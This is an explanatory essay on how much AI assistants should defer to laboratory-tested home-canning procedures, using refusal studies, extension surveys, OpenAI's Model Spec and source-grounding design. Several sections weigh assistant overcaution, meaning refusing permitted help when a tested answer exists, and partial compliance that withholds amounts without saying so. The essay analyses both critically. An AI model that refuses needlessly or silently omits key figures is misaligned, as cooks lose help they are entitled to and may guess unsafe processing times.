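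Equipment can also put a cook outside the tested conditions. In a survey of Texas volunteers, Anding and Fry counted 60 who had canned vegetables in a pressure cooker, a practice they class as unsafe. Pakola's experiments suggest that a longer processing time might make it safe for at least one food, but Pakola wanted more research first. Cooks outside the United States may not be able to buy the jars a recipe specifies. A half-liter jar holds about 6 percent more than a US pint. Healthy Canning treats the two as the same size, which is probably harmless, but an assistant that deferred strictly could not give a processing time for the half-liter jar.

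### How regional extension services filled gaps

Some gaps have closed because a state or region did its own work, sometimes on foods that few people elsewhere would can. The Counter reports that the national center links to 23 extension services with their own food preservation material, including Alaska's, which has published recipes for canning walrus, moose and caribou.

Salsa shows how a regional recipe can spread. The USDA guide once had a single salsa recipe, according to Utah State University (USU) Extension. Hillers and Dougherty tested more at Washington State University for *Salsa Recipes for Canning* (1996), a bulletin that served Washington, Oregon and Idaho. USU attached six of their recipes to its copy of the guide. The National Center for Home Food Preservation now points cooks to ten tested salsas.

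The drawbacks of strict deference therefore depend on which institutions an assistant recognizes. If it accepted only the national guide, it would have nothing to offer the cook with the moose. The same choice arises with company recipes. In a segment for Utah Public Radio (2026), Melanie Jekwes named the *Ball Blue Book* as one of three main sources of research-tested recipes, but an assistant that followed Iowa State's 2021 policy would have refused to give any of its recipes.

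A cook who is determined to can a family salsa could also have it tested. The national center suggests asking the county extension office for the names of private testing companies. Few people are likely to pay for testing to can a few jars, but someone who makes the salsa every year or wants to publish the recipe might.

### Where home canners get their recipes

A cook who gets no answer from an assistant will usually have other sources, most of which are not extension services. *Home Canning Statistics* reports that 43.5 percent of home canners in a national telephone survey in 2000 and 2001 got their instructions from friends or relatives. *How Knowledge, Experience, and Educational Level Influence the Use of Informal and Formal Sources* (2014) reports on questionnaires that West Virginia University's extension staff collected from 1,633 canners at fairs in 2010. About 90 percent named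 family members as their first source, and the local extension office was among the least used. But canners turned to books and other formal sources more as they gained experience.

Even people who volunteer for extension mostly look elsewhere. Anding and Fry's respondents were Texas Master Gardeners, whom the state's extension service trains to advise the public on growing food. Of the 1,076 who had canned in the past year, these shares used each source most often:

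| Source of recipes and information | Share of canners |
|---|---|
| *Ball Blue Book* | 51% |
| Family and friends | 38% |
| General cookbooks | 36% |
| Extension publications and websites | 18% |
| YouTube | 16% |
| USDA | 13% |
| National Center for Home Food Preservation | 11% |
| Pinterest | 10% |

About 29 percent said they adapted recipes. Among everyone who had preserved food in any way, one in eight had canned unpickled vegetables in boiling water, the mistake that caused the Ohio potluck outbreak. Only 16 percent of the Master Gardeners invited to take the survey responded, and those who like canning were probably more likely to respond.

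Other surveys found even more unsafe canning. Anding's *Assessment of Canning Practices* found that 90 of 148 recent canners at Texas extension workshops during the pandemic reported at least one unsafe method. The internet was their most popular source of canning information. The National Agricultural Library's *Canning Timeline Table* reports that up to 57 percent of canners in a 2005 national survey used unsafe methods. Those figures cover everything from canning green beans in boiling water to sealing jam without processing it, so they don't measure how many people were in danger of botulism.

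Online recipes are a poor substitute for tested ones. Savoie and Perry found that most of the 56 blog salsa recipes they studied had too little acid, and 12 did not have enough even for the tomatoes alone. Only eight explained how to adjust for altitude. The blogs more often left instructions out than got them wrong, and those that linked to USDA, extension or Ball did better. The size of a blog's following made no difference. Professional editors can make mistakes too. According to The Counter, the food magazine *Bon Appétit* had to retract a video on canning lobster and mussels because the method didn't heat them enough.

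Some canners reject official advice. *‘Rebel Canning’ Is Having a Moment, Whether or Not It Should* (2023) describes online groups such as Totally Rebel Canning Recipes, with about 70,000 members, and Freedom Canners, with nearly 100,000. A cook told by an assistant that nobody has tested a family salsa recipe would find a friendlier answer in these groups.

### What people do after a refusal

Nobody seems to have studied what home canners do after an AI assistant refuses to help them, but one study tested how people react to refusals in general. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 AI responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were correct, some were false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied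 with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than correct ones.

An explanation helped when refusals were rare, raising average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, the improvement was not statistically significant. Refusals did not lower people's overall opinion of the AI, except among participants with a strong need for definite answers. They also did not make people trust its other answers more, so a cook whose salsa recipe is refused is unlikely to put more trust in the AI's canning time for green beans. The explanations covered only why the AI couldn't answer and offered no alternative, whereas an assistant could suggest a tested salsa.

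A cook who is annoyed by advice to freeze salsa may still follow it. The reaction to Iowa State's decision on the *Ball Blue Book* is more relevant, because the university had withdrawn its approval of recipes that people already used. Two home canners told The Counter that they still trusted Ball's recipes, and the moderators of an online canning forum with nearly 80,000 members decided not to flag the recipes as untested. In a 1990 study that the West Virginia report cites, a third of a group of experienced canners refused to follow the advice in an extension bulletin.

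### When refusing does more harm than answering

Suppose many cooks ask for help with a family salsa. If the assistant refuses, some will can a recipe from a blog, and the rest will freeze their salsa or make a tested one. If the assistant instead writes a cautious recipe with plenty of acid, suppose they all use it. Refusing then does more harm if:

**Share who turn to a blog × share of blog recipes with too little acid > share of the assistant's recipes with too little acid**

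Savoie and Perry's study supplies the middle figure, 91 percent. The share of cooks who would have to turn to a blog depends on how often the assistant gets the acid wrong:

| Assistant's recipes with too little acid | Refusing does more harm if more than this share turn to a blog |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 55% |

If a third of the cooks turned to blogs, refusing would do more harm than an assistant that got the acid wrong less than 30 percent of the time. Nobody has measured that error rate, but a capable model that aimed for the acid level in *Choice Salsa* could probably stay well below it. Savoie and Perry allow half a tablespoon of bottled lemon juice per cup of tomatoes. The rest of the juice in *Choice Salsa* comes to 2.33 tablespoons per cup of peppers and onions, while the blogs averaged 0.94. For a salsa with 6 cups of tomatoes and 5 cups of peppers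 and onions:

**Average blog: (6 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.94) = 7.7 tablespoons**

**Level in *Choice Salsa*: (6 × 0.5) + (5 × 2.33) = 14.7 tablespoons**

The second salsa would be sour, but it would have nearly twice the acid. It would still be untested. If the family also adds black beans or thickens the salsa with cornstarch, extra lemon juice alone may not make it safe.

The 91 percent figure may also overstate how dangerous the blogs are. *Choice Salsa* is a demanding benchmark, and one USDA salsa made with paste tomatoes has only 1.9 tablespoons of acid per cup. If half as many blog recipes were really short of acid, twice as many cooks would have to turn to blogs before refusing did more harm.

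Boiling is the worst alternative for low-acid foods. By the lethality formula, a minute at 240°F at the cold spot kills as many *C. botulinum* spores as about 36 minutes at 212°F. If a cook would otherwise boil jars of nopales, even a rough pressure-canning time would make them much safer. This is the hardest case for strict deference, because an answer that no process authority would approve could still prevent a poisoning. Freezing is safer than either, though, so the rough time helps only people who would have ignored advice to freeze, and it could tempt others who would have followed that advice.

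The assistant can partly control what share of cooks turn to a blog. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes direct refusals from those that give a reason and those that redirect the user. A cook has less need of a blog if the assistant provides the recipe for *Choice Salsa*, explains why the family recipe is uncertain and gives directions for freezing it. If that lowered the share from a third to 5 percent, an assistant that wrote its own recipes would need an error rate below 4.6 percent to do less harm than one that deferred in this way.

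The same study describes *partial compliance*, in which a model gives general information that the user can't act on, without saying that it is refusing. In canning this would be the worst way to refuse, because a cook who reads "use enough acid and process the jars long enough" may not realize that the assistant has left out the amount of acid and the processing time, and may guess them.

Sending people to extension is reasonable, but local help varies. Only a fifth of the Texas Master Gardeners knew of food preservation workshops from their local agents. More than half had received questions about preserving food, yet they rated their confidence in answering questions about pressure canning at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. Workshops seem to help where they exist. *Impact of a Community-Based Extension Boiling-Water-Bath Canning Workshop* (Henley, Matava and colleagues, 2026) found that a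 three-hour class made 324 participants more confident about using laboratory-tested recipes and contacting an agent.

Extension can also make the blogs safer. UMaine Extension's *Content Creator’s Food Safety Style Guide and Checklist* explains to people who publish recipes for acid foods how to follow USDA's guidelines. If bloggers used it, a refusal would do less harm, because a cook who then turned to a blog would find safer recipes.

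The calculation assumes that people have a safe fallback, such as freezing food instead of canning it, but parents looking for formula during the 2022 shortage often had none.

### Slow corrections and uncertain funding

An assistant that defers strictly also repeats the institutions' mistakes and is as slow as they are to correct them. It would have kept giving USDA's directions for elderberries for years after researchers measured the berries' pH, and it would repeat the likely misprint in the blueberry pie filling recipe. Savoie and Perry noticed that much of the information they marked as incorrect on the blogs was incomplete or outdated guidance from official sources. An assistant that learned from such pages could present a withdrawn instruction as the tested one.

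The assistant could avoid this without writing its own procedures, by warning the cook when newer evidence contradicts the printed procedure. But strict deference means giving the procedure unchanged, so it doesn't clearly allow even a warning.

New procedures depend on grants. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's first project ended in 2005, and it then had money for only limited projects through 2008. If testing stopped, an assistant could keep giving out the old recipes, but they would become less reliable as crops and products changed.

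Assistants could weaken the National Center for Home Food Preservation's case for funding. In a demonstration version of its visitor survey, *Survey*, the center told users that it needed to show they were benefiting from the site to keep its funding. It asked whether they had found the information helpful and planned to follow it. A cook who gets *Choice Salsa* from an assistant and never visits the site can't answer those questions. A link to the site would help only if people clicked on it.

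### Whether deference protects testing

A defender of strict deference could accept these drawbacks and still argue that the practice protects testing. If assistants offered a plausible canning time for any food, fewer cooks would ask for tested recipes, and funders would have less reason to pay for testing. More people would then rely on times nobody had tested.

This is a serious concern, because a test is expensive and anyone can copy the result for free. But home canners don't pay for the center's tests directly, so refusing their requests does not by itself fund any testing. Counting the refusals could help. A developer could tell the national center how many people had asked about canning nopales or red chile sauce, which the center may otherwise never learn. The center could use the numbers to choose what to test and to support a grant application.

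Deference also makes it clearer who is responsible for a procedure. If an assistant repeats a published recipe exactly, a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to tell, and the institution can correct it for everyone. If the assistant composed the recipe for one cook, no institution is responsible for it, and the developer may never see it. This is a good reason to name the source of every procedure and label anything untested. It is a weaker reason to refuse, because a cook who is refused may get just as sick from a blog's salsa recipe, and nobody is likely to trace the illness to the assistant.

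Developers therefore have incentives to err in both directions. A developer that counts only the harm from its assistant's own answers will make the assistant refuse too often. Training on user ratings may instead make it refuse too rarely. Nahar and colleagues warn that if people prefer a false answer to a refusal, such training can teach a model to guess, which in canning would mean inventing a processing time.

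## Degrees of deference, applied to hard cases

An assistant has more options than refusing and guessing. Five policies cover the range:

1. *Text only.* The assistant gives the published procedure for the exact product, container and conditions, along with any published warning or alternative. It does the arithmetic the procedure calls for, such as the amount for a 200-gallon tank, but changes nothing and adds no explanation of its own. This is strict deference.
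2. *Permitted changes.* The assistant also makes changes that the institution allows, either in the recipe or in a separate list.
3. *Added safety.* The assistant also suggests changes that no institution has listed, if there is good evidence that they make the procedure safer.
4. *Principles.* The assistant gives tested procedures, makes permitted changes and explains the science behind both. If no tested procedure exists, it explains why, but gives no steps for an untested one.
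5. *Free composition.* The assistant writes whatever procedure the user wants and warns that nobody has tested it.

The added safety policy involves a limited kind of synthesis, because even a cautious change can produce a combination that nobody has tested. The principles policy rules out such synthesis, so it allows the assistant to make fewer changes than the added safety policy does, though the assistant can say more.

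### Explaining a procedure and altering it

An assistant can explain a tested canning recipe without changing the ingredients or the processing time. For example, it can tell a cook that the lemon juice in *Choice Salsa* makes up for the low-acid peppers and onions, and the cook still adds the full cup and a half. But if the assistant says one cup would probably be enough, it has changed the recipe.

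The difference between a principle and a procedure is harder to see when no tested procedure exists. "A low-acid salsa needs a pressure canner" is a principle. Adding "for about an hour" turns it into an untested procedure, even though it still sounds like an explanation. One way to check an answer is to ask whether a cook could process a jar from it alone, as they could if it gave the canner, the jar size and the time.

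Explanations can also create risk. A cook who learns that laboratories round processing times up may take two minutes off, wrongly assuming that every recipe has that margin. Extension staff evidently accept this risk. *Play it Safe! Safe Changes and Substitutions to Tested Canning Recipes* (Blakeslee, Garden-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) explains how acidity, thickness, piece size and jar size affect safety before it lists any changes. Explanations also help people who already have an unsafe method, such as the woman who canned nopales in Fresno County.

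### Changes that add safety

Freezing food instead of canning it is the clearest example of a change that adds safety. *C. botulinum* can't grow in a freezer, whatever the food's acidity or thickness, so the assistant doesn't need any measurements of the recipe. Blakeslee and colleagues recommend freezing a salsa that isn't safe to can, or refrigerating it for up to two weeks. UC ANR gives the same advice to cooks who make up their own recipes. Because this advice is already published, even a text-only assistant can pass it on.

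Institutions permit other safe changes in only one direction. Penn State Extension's *what can you change in a canning recipe* lets a cook replace the vinegar in a salsa with lemon juice, but not lemon juice with vinegar. It also lets the cook use less of any vegetable except the tomatoes.

Under the added-safety policy, an assistant could suggest adding an extra tablespoon of lemon juice to a tested salsa. The extra acid lowers the pH, so it does not raise the risk of botulism. The benefit is small, though, because the tested amount was already enough.

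Extra lemon juice offers much less protection when the cook has already made the recipe riskier. Suppose the cook adds one more cup of peppers to the 9 cups of peppers and onions in *Choice Salsa*, and the assistant suggests another 2⅔ tablespoons of lemon juice to keep the same ratio of juice to vegetables. The salsa may well be acidic enough, but the extra solids can change how it heats. This is ordinary synthesis, because the assistant is guessing that the juice makes up for an unsafe change.

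Extra processing time has the same limitation. Blakeslee and colleagues tell cooks who process pints and quarts of tomatoes together to use the time for quarts, which gives the pints more heat than they need. But nobody knows how many minutes a recipe thickened with extra starch or flour needs, and University of New Hampshire Cooperative Extension's *What to Look for When Determining the Safety of Home Canning Recipes* warns that adding time does not make it safe.

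Some changes to a tested procedure only look safer. Blakeslee and colleagues require lemon juice in canned tomatoes with both boiling-water and pressure canners, although a cook might expect the pressure canner's higher temperature to make the juice unnecessary.

Outside canning, "more cautious" often has no clear direction at all:

| Quantity | Risk of too little | Risk of too much |
|---|---|---|
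| Lemon juice in a tested salsa | Botulism | Sour taste |
| Processing time for a tested food | Botulism or spoilage | Overcooked food |
| Days between last spray and harvest | Excess residue | Late damage from pests |
| Powder in infant formula | Poor growth, water intoxication | Dehydration, high sodium |
| Temperature of water for formula | Surviving bacteria | Burns, lost nutrients |
| Pesticide rate | Surviving pests, resistance | Illegal use, more exposure |

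Adding more lemon juice, processing jars for longer or waiting more days before harvest is likely, at worst, to give a poorer meal or crop, but an error in either direction can do more serious harm when it involves the amount of formula powder, the water temperature or the pesticide rate.

A 5-ounce bottle of infant formula needs two and a half scoops. Rounding up to three makes it 20 percent too strong and rounding down to two makes it 20 percent too weak, so an assistant can't err on the side of caution by rounding in either direction.

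Applying less herbicide than the label rate is usually lawful, but it may not kill the weeds. A farmer who applies 1 pint per acre instead of the labeled 1.5, then has to repeat the treatment, ends up using 2 pints per acre. Repeated low doses can also breed resistance, because weeds that tolerate the herbicide slightly better are more likely to survive and set seed.

An assistant should therefore suggest an unlisted safety change only if erring in just one direction could cause serious harm and the change helps regardless of the unmeasured facts. Freezing passes this test, and so does adding extra acid to an otherwise unchanged salsa. In canning, official guidance already includes the most useful changes that pass, so the added-safety policy offers little beyond what is already permitted.

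### Eight cases

The table applies the policies to eight questions. The "Added safety" column shows only what an assistant could suggest beyond the permitted changes, and the "Principles" column shows what it would explain.

| Case | Text only | Permitted changes | Added safety | Principles | Free composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dried oregano in a tested tomato sauce | Only what the recipe lists | A small amount | Add it when serving | Why thickness matters | Any herbs, fresh or dried |
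| Extra peppers in salsa | None | Only as a swap the recipe allows | Nothing | Why peppers need acid | More peppers and more lemon juice |
| 12-ounce jar instead of a pint | No time | The pint time | Nothing | Why jar size matters | A shorter, estimated time |
| Pumpkin butter | Freeze it | Freeze it | Nothing | Why batches differ | An invented time |
| Two herbicides whose labels don't mention mixing | Each label's own directions | A lawful mixture, in a published order, after a jar test | Spray them separately | Why order matters | Its own mixing order |
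| 5-ounce bottle of formula | 3 scoops in 6 ounces of water, feed 5 | The same | Nothing | Why strength matters | Perhaps 3 scoops in 5 ounces |
| Agencies that disagree on water temperature | One agency's text | The same | Nothing | Why they disagree | A temperature in between |
| Salsa with extra peppers, canned last month | Throw it out | The same | Nothing | Why it may look normal | A guess at whether it is safe |

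The oregano is usually fine. Penn State Extension lets cooks change the types and amounts of dried herbs and spices in a recipe, but not add extra fresh herbs. Healthy Canning's *safe tweaking of home canning recipes* quotes Brian Nummer, a food safety specialist at Utah State University, who wrote in 2015 that 1 to 2 teaspoons of dry ground spice per jar would not affect a tested recipe, provided it did not change the food's thickness. Nummer reasoned that because laboratories had tested nearly all recipes with or without small amounts of salt, small amounts of other dry seasonings should not matter either. This is an expert's inference, and a list of permitted changes can include oregano even if nobody has tested it. An assistant could have made the same inference, but Nummer was accountable for it as the university's specialist.

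Whether a cook can add extra peppers depends on what "extra" means. Blakeslee and colleagues let cooks swap sweet peppers for hot ones, measure for measure, and UC ANR forbids increasing the total. But the *Choice Salsa* notes allow any split between peppers and onions, so a cook who wants 7 cups of peppers can use them by cutting the onions to 2 cups. An assistant that ignored the recipe's notes would refuse this harmless request.

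A cook may use a 12-ounce jar in place of a pint and process it for the pint time, according to Blakeslee and colleagues. This published permission is useful because a smaller jar heats faster but also cools faster, and cooling supplied most of the lethality in Pakola's stewed tomatoes and in Etzel and colleagues' applesauce. The faster heating probably matters more, but the rule saves the assistant from having to work that out. The rule doesn't justify shortening the time or substituting a larger jar, and no approved salsa recipe uses a jar larger than a pint.

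Under the first four policies, the assistant would tell the cook to freeze or refrigerate pumpkin butter. The National Center for Home Food Preservation warns that the large amount of sugar may not be enough to stop dangerous bacteria, because water activity, acidity and thickness vary between batches. An assistant that explains this can also discourage the cook from relying on the sugar to make canning safe, as it helps do in some jams. UC ANR adds that anyone who gives away a jar should tell the recipient how to store it. A cook might not think of this, since a jar of pumpkin butter looks like something for the pantry.

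If neither herbicide label mentions mixing, the assistant must first find out whether the mixture is legal where the farmer is. It may be legal in North Dakota, so the assistant can give one university's mixing order and describe a jar test to a farmer there. The jar test is irrelevant in Manitoba because the mixture is illegal. Spraying the products separately follows each manufacturer's tested directions but requires another pass over the field, and the products can still interact on the crop.

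If a user has already canned the food, the assistant can still check what they did against the lists of permitted changes. If the user put tested salsa in 12-ounce jars and gave them the pint time, the jars are as safe as any others. If the user stopped at 18 minutes of a 20-minute process, or added two cups of beans, no published procedure covers the jars and the assistant should advise throwing them out. Freezing the jars after a month on the shelf would not help, because freezing does not destroy toxin that has already formed. The assistant should also ask whether anyone has eaten from the batch, and advise anyone who has to get medical help at once if they have blurred vision or trouble swallowing.

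Food canned that morning could probably still go in the refrigerator or freezer, because toxin takes days to form. An assistant should look for a published instruction for this situation before relying on that reasoning, since the cook may misremember when the jars came out of the canner.

Across the eight cases, the principles policy usually gives the most useful answer. The text-only policy needlessly rules out the oregano and the small jar, and free composition is most tempting when nobody can check the result.

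### Choosing between authorities

Extension services sometimes disagree about permitted changes. UC ANR allows a bit of tomato paste to thicken a tested salsa, while Blakeslee and colleagues forbid thickening salsa before canning. They also forbid increasing the dried herbs in a salsa, which Penn State allows, even though they list an earlier version of Penn State's page among their references. An assistant that makes permitted changes has to decide whose permission counts. These rules, applied in order, settle most conflicts:

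1. **Jurisdiction.** Follow the law where the user is. If no law applies, start with the national or local body that advises people there.
2. **Product label.** Use the label on the user's own container for anything specific to the product, such as a scoop ratio or a pesticide rate.
3. **Risk group.** Where a body gives separate advice for people at higher risk, find out whether it applies to the user.
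4. **Specific over general.** Prefer a recipe's own notes, or a page about one food, to a general list.
5. **Date.** Use a body's latest advice in place of its earlier advice, and treat a withdrawal as a warning even if other bodies haven't repeated it.

If the authorities still disagree, the assistant can look for an option that all of them accept. For a thin salsa, UC ANR suggests draining it after opening the jar instead of adding tomato paste, and Blakeslee and colleagues suggest straining it before serving. Both thicken the salsa without anyone having to decide about the paste. With herbs, the cook can keep to the recipe's amount and add more at the table. If there is no such option and one side is clearly safer, the assistant should choose the stricter advice and mention the disagreement. It should never average the conflicting recommendations.

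Date comes last because a newer page isn't always better. Blakeslee and colleagues' list, revised in March 2024, states that no tested recipes exist for canning elderberries at home. But the elderberry page by Barbara Ingham, one of the list's four authors, makes an exception for carefully weighed jam and jelly. The elderberry page is the better guide because a short list covering every kind of food has less room for exceptions.

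A general list can also be too permissive. Blakeslee and colleagues let cooks combine vegetables if each has a tested recipe, using the longest of the processing times. Andress warned in 2020 that the longest time may not always be right for untested mixtures of tomatoes and other vegetables. The assistant should apply this warning to any mixture with tomatoes. For other mixtures, it could give Blakeslee and colleagues' rule, along with their advice that freezing gives a better result.

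For infant formula, the procedure to follow depends on the country and on the baby's age and health. A parent in London should follow the NHS and use water at 70°C or hotter. A parent in Ohio with a healthy eight-month-old can follow the label, while one with a premature newborn should follow CDC's advice for high-risk babies. All three should use the ratio of powder to water given on the can.

The label can still conflict with the advice for the baby's risk group. A premature baby may need a specialty formula that loses nutrients in hot water. Sterile ready-to-feed formula, FDA's first choice for high-risk babies, avoids the problem if a suitable one is available. Otherwise the baby's doctor has to weigh the risks, and an assistant that picked a temperature would be making a medical decision without the baby's records.

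### What AI developers' published policies say

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version told the model to avoid "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm" (OpenAI, 2025). Canning fits this wording badly, because the harm may come months later, when somebody opens the jar. In risky situations, the model was to suggest precautions, acknowledge its lack of expertise and give generic advice. But generic advice doesn't tell a cook how many minutes to process the jars.

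A separate rule for sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance required the model to give information with a short disclaimer but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. When rumors spread that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT's behavior had changed, according to The Decoder. The rule would suit questions about formula for a premature baby. It suits canning less well, because the definitive answer is usually in a free public document and a disclaimer doesn't make a wrong processing time safer.

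The same version also warned against too much caution. In one example, a user on a video call is chopping vegetables with a loose grip. A reply that only recommends professional guidance counts as a violation because it withholds help. Yet when a first-time user asks how to use a chainsaw, almost the same recommendation is presented as the right answer. OpenAI told the model to consider the level of risk and the skill needed to manage it. By those criteria, canning falls somewhere between chopping vegetables and using a chainsaw, so the examples don't settle how much help a beginner should get.

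The guidance on uncertainty is more useful. OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, declining to give a canning time is better than giving a wrong one with a warning but worse than giving a right one with a warning. The first comparison counts against free composition, but OpenAI did not say how sure an assistant should be before answering.

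In one of its examples, which is closer to the canning problem, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a string of 32 characters that software calculates from the text. The model may give a well-known hash that it remembers. For a less common word, it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. A wrong hash is a violation even if the model hedges. A model can likewise remember a canning time or look it up, but it can't get it right by estimating.

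OpenAI told its model to express uncertain numbers with round figures, words such as "about," or a range. That general rule would work badly here. If a model can't establish whether a salsa needs 15 or 20 minutes and answers "15 to 20 minutes," the cook may stop at 15. The model should look up the time or decline to give one.

None of these passages on risk, regulated advice and uncertainty mentions tested procedures, or explains which official body to follow when two disagree.

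OpenAI replaced this version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms and attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. In canning, those norms would presumably favor tested recipes, and the people affected would include the guests who eat the salsa.

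Respect for human agency favors explaining the risk. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that has the model raise consequences the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of the user's eventual decision as the user's actual decision. An assistant following this passage would explain the botulism risk of canning a family salsa and offer to help freeze it instead. It is less clear what the assistant should do if the cook understands the risk and still wants a processing time. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

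Publishing a policy doesn't ensure that models follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its policy. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. In its main comparison, each developer's own model judged whether the answers met that developer's policy. GPT-4.1 met OpenAI's policy 79 percent of the time on average, but scored lower on regulated advice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 84 percent against Anthropic's policy. Both models are now old, and a model that misapplies a rule when answering may make the same mistake when judging.

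In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft of its 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code will guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models can fill some of the gaps themselves. Constantin describes most of the new rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An extension service could therefore instruct its own assistant to follow the principles policy and apply the service's preferred rules for conflicting advice, while a cook who asks a general chatbot gets the defaults.

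## How to ground an assistant's answers in tested sources

A cook at 5,000 feet asks an assistant how to can green beans in quart jars. The answer is already in the USDA guide, so the assistant only has to find the right row of the right table and pass it on unchanged. *Source grounding* means tying an answer to identified passages of a chosen document, so that people can check the answer against them. It takes nine steps:

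1. Choose the sources and record the date of each.
2. Remove superseded editions.
3. Identify the exact case, including the food, jar, equipment and altitude.
4. Ask the user for any missing fact that would change the answer.
5. Retrieve the passage that fits the case.
6. Reproduce the passage without rewriting it.
7. Check every number against the source.
8. Show the source.
9. Refer the user to someone else if nothing fits.

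The guide's vegetable chapter, USDA's *Selecting, Preparing, and Canning Vegetables and Vegetable Products* (1994), gives 25 minutes for quarts of snap beans (green beans). The pressure depends on the canner's gauge. A *dial gauge* has a needle, which should read 13 pounds at 4,001 to 6,000 feet. A *weighted gauge* is a weight on the vent that rocks when the canner reaches a set pressure, and it should be set to 15 pounds above 1,000 feet. The cook hasn't said which gauge the canner has, so the assistant can't give a single pressure yet.

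### Choosing and dating the sources

In *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose rules for the material a farming assistant may use. Each entry must keep the original text with its publisher, date and region. The rules exclude expired policies, unverifiable doses, and anonymous or advertisement-like pages. The proposal has no experimental results, but its rules would suit canning well.

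A canning assistant could start with the USDA guide, the national center's website and the user's state extension service. That list would exclude Common Sense Home's *How to Can Green Beans*, a recipe page with the correct times for pints and quarts but the wrong pressures. It gives 10 pounds for a dial gauge and 11 for a weighted one, the reverse of the official figures for low elevations. An assistant that searched the open web could repeat these pressures and cite the page.

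Old copies of official pages are harder to exclude because they come from trusted institutions. The University of Maine's website still has a bean sheet from Penn State Cooperative Extension (2000). It looks up to date because its altitude columns match the current ones, but it lists a 2-minute wait before opening the depressurized canner, and Penn State now says 10 minutes. A system that kept both versions could give either number.

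The newest copy of a source can also be wrong. In the web version of Penn State Extension's *Let's Preserve* (2023), the last dial-gauge column is headed "0-8,000 ft," so a cook at 5,000 feet fits both the 13-pound and 14-pound columns. An earlier PDF of the sheet, by Zepp, Hirneisen and LaBorde (2020), has the correct heading, 6,001 to 8,000 feet. Software could catch this mistake when it loads the page by checking whether any altitude falls in two columns for the same gauge.

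Removing a page from an assistant's sources takes little work. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) describe a Bengali farming assistant with about 2,100 passages of official guidance from Bangladesh. They took out ten passages and put them back. Rebuilding the search index took a median of 0.2 seconds, and the language model needed no retraining. Learning that an institution has withdrawn a page is harder, since the notice may be a one-page list of corrections like the University of Georgia's in 2020.

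### Asking for the missing fact

The bean table covers two jar sizes, each with four altitude bands for a dial gauge and two for a weighted gauge, which makes 12 combinations. Choosing quart jars leaves six, and an altitude of 5,000 feet leaves two, one for each gauge. Software can do this filtering and then ask about any remaining difference, in this case the type of gauge. It doesn't need to ask whether the cook will pack the beans hot or raw, because the times and pressures are the same for both.

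The table below gives the steam temperature at 5,000 feet for four settings, and how fast *C. botulinum* spores die at each compared with the rate at USDA's dial setting. The calculation assumes standard air pressure, pure steam and a z-value of 10°C.

| Setting at 5,000 feet | Steam temperature | Relative speed of killing |
|---|---|---|
| Dial gauge, 13 pounds (USDA) | 240.6°F (115.9°C) | 1 |
| Weighted gauge, 15 pounds (USDA) | 244.8°F (118.2°C) | 1.7 |
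| Dial gauge, 11 pounds (sea-level figure) | 236.0°F (113.4°C) | 0.56 |
| Weighted gauge, 10 pounds (sea-level figure) | 233.6°F (112.0°C) | 0.41 |

If the assistant guesses that the cook has a dial gauge and answers "13 pounds," a cook with a weighted gauge usually can't follow the instruction, because most weighted gauges offer only 5, 10 or 15 pounds. If the cook settles for 10, the spores die less than half as fast as they would at USDA's dial setting. The opposite guess is less dangerous, because 15 pounds on an accurate dial gauge would mainly overcook the beans.

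The assistant could give both pressures, labeled by gauge type, instead of asking which type the canner has. That would be acceptable here, but the cook might still read the wrong one, and the list would soon be too long if more facts were missing. If the cook doesn't know the gauge type, the assistant can describe both types.

KrishokTech handles a similar problem, in which a farmer asks which pesticide to spray on yellow spots without naming the crop. Before searching, the system uses rules and word lists, not a language model, to check the question for a crop name. If it finds none, it stops and prompts the farmer for one. Reza and colleagues tested the check on 200 real questions from farmers. It halted all 30 that named no crop and let the other 170 through.

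Because there were only 30 such questions, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5 percent. Recognizing that a question names a crop is also easier than identifying the crop, which the system did correctly for 95.5 percent of the 200 questions. A canning assistant would need the same check for each fact that affects the procedure.

The facts a user gives can also conflict. If a farmer asks about potatoes but attaches a photo of a rice leaf, KrishokTech withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one crop. It did so in 453 of 454 test cases with conflicting crops, 400 of them synthetic, and never when the photo and text agreed. Similarly, if a cook types "weighted gauge" but attaches a photo of a dial gauge, a canning assistant could withhold advice until the cook confirms which gauge they have.

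Facts can change during a conversation too. In 75 constructed dialogues in which the farmer switched crops, KrishokTech always cleared the previous crop's disease details. A cook who switches from beans to corn still has the same canner and altitude, but needs a new processing time.

### Retrieving the right passage

A search program that ranks passages by similar wording can easily choose the wrong table. In UC ANR's *Canning Guide 4 Tables* (2020), the tables for asparagus and beans have the same dial-gauge pressures and altitude columns, but quarts of asparagus need 40 minutes and quarts of beans need 25. If an assistant gave the bean times to a cook canning quarts of asparagus, the cook would stop 15 minutes early, even though the assistant had copied every number correctly.

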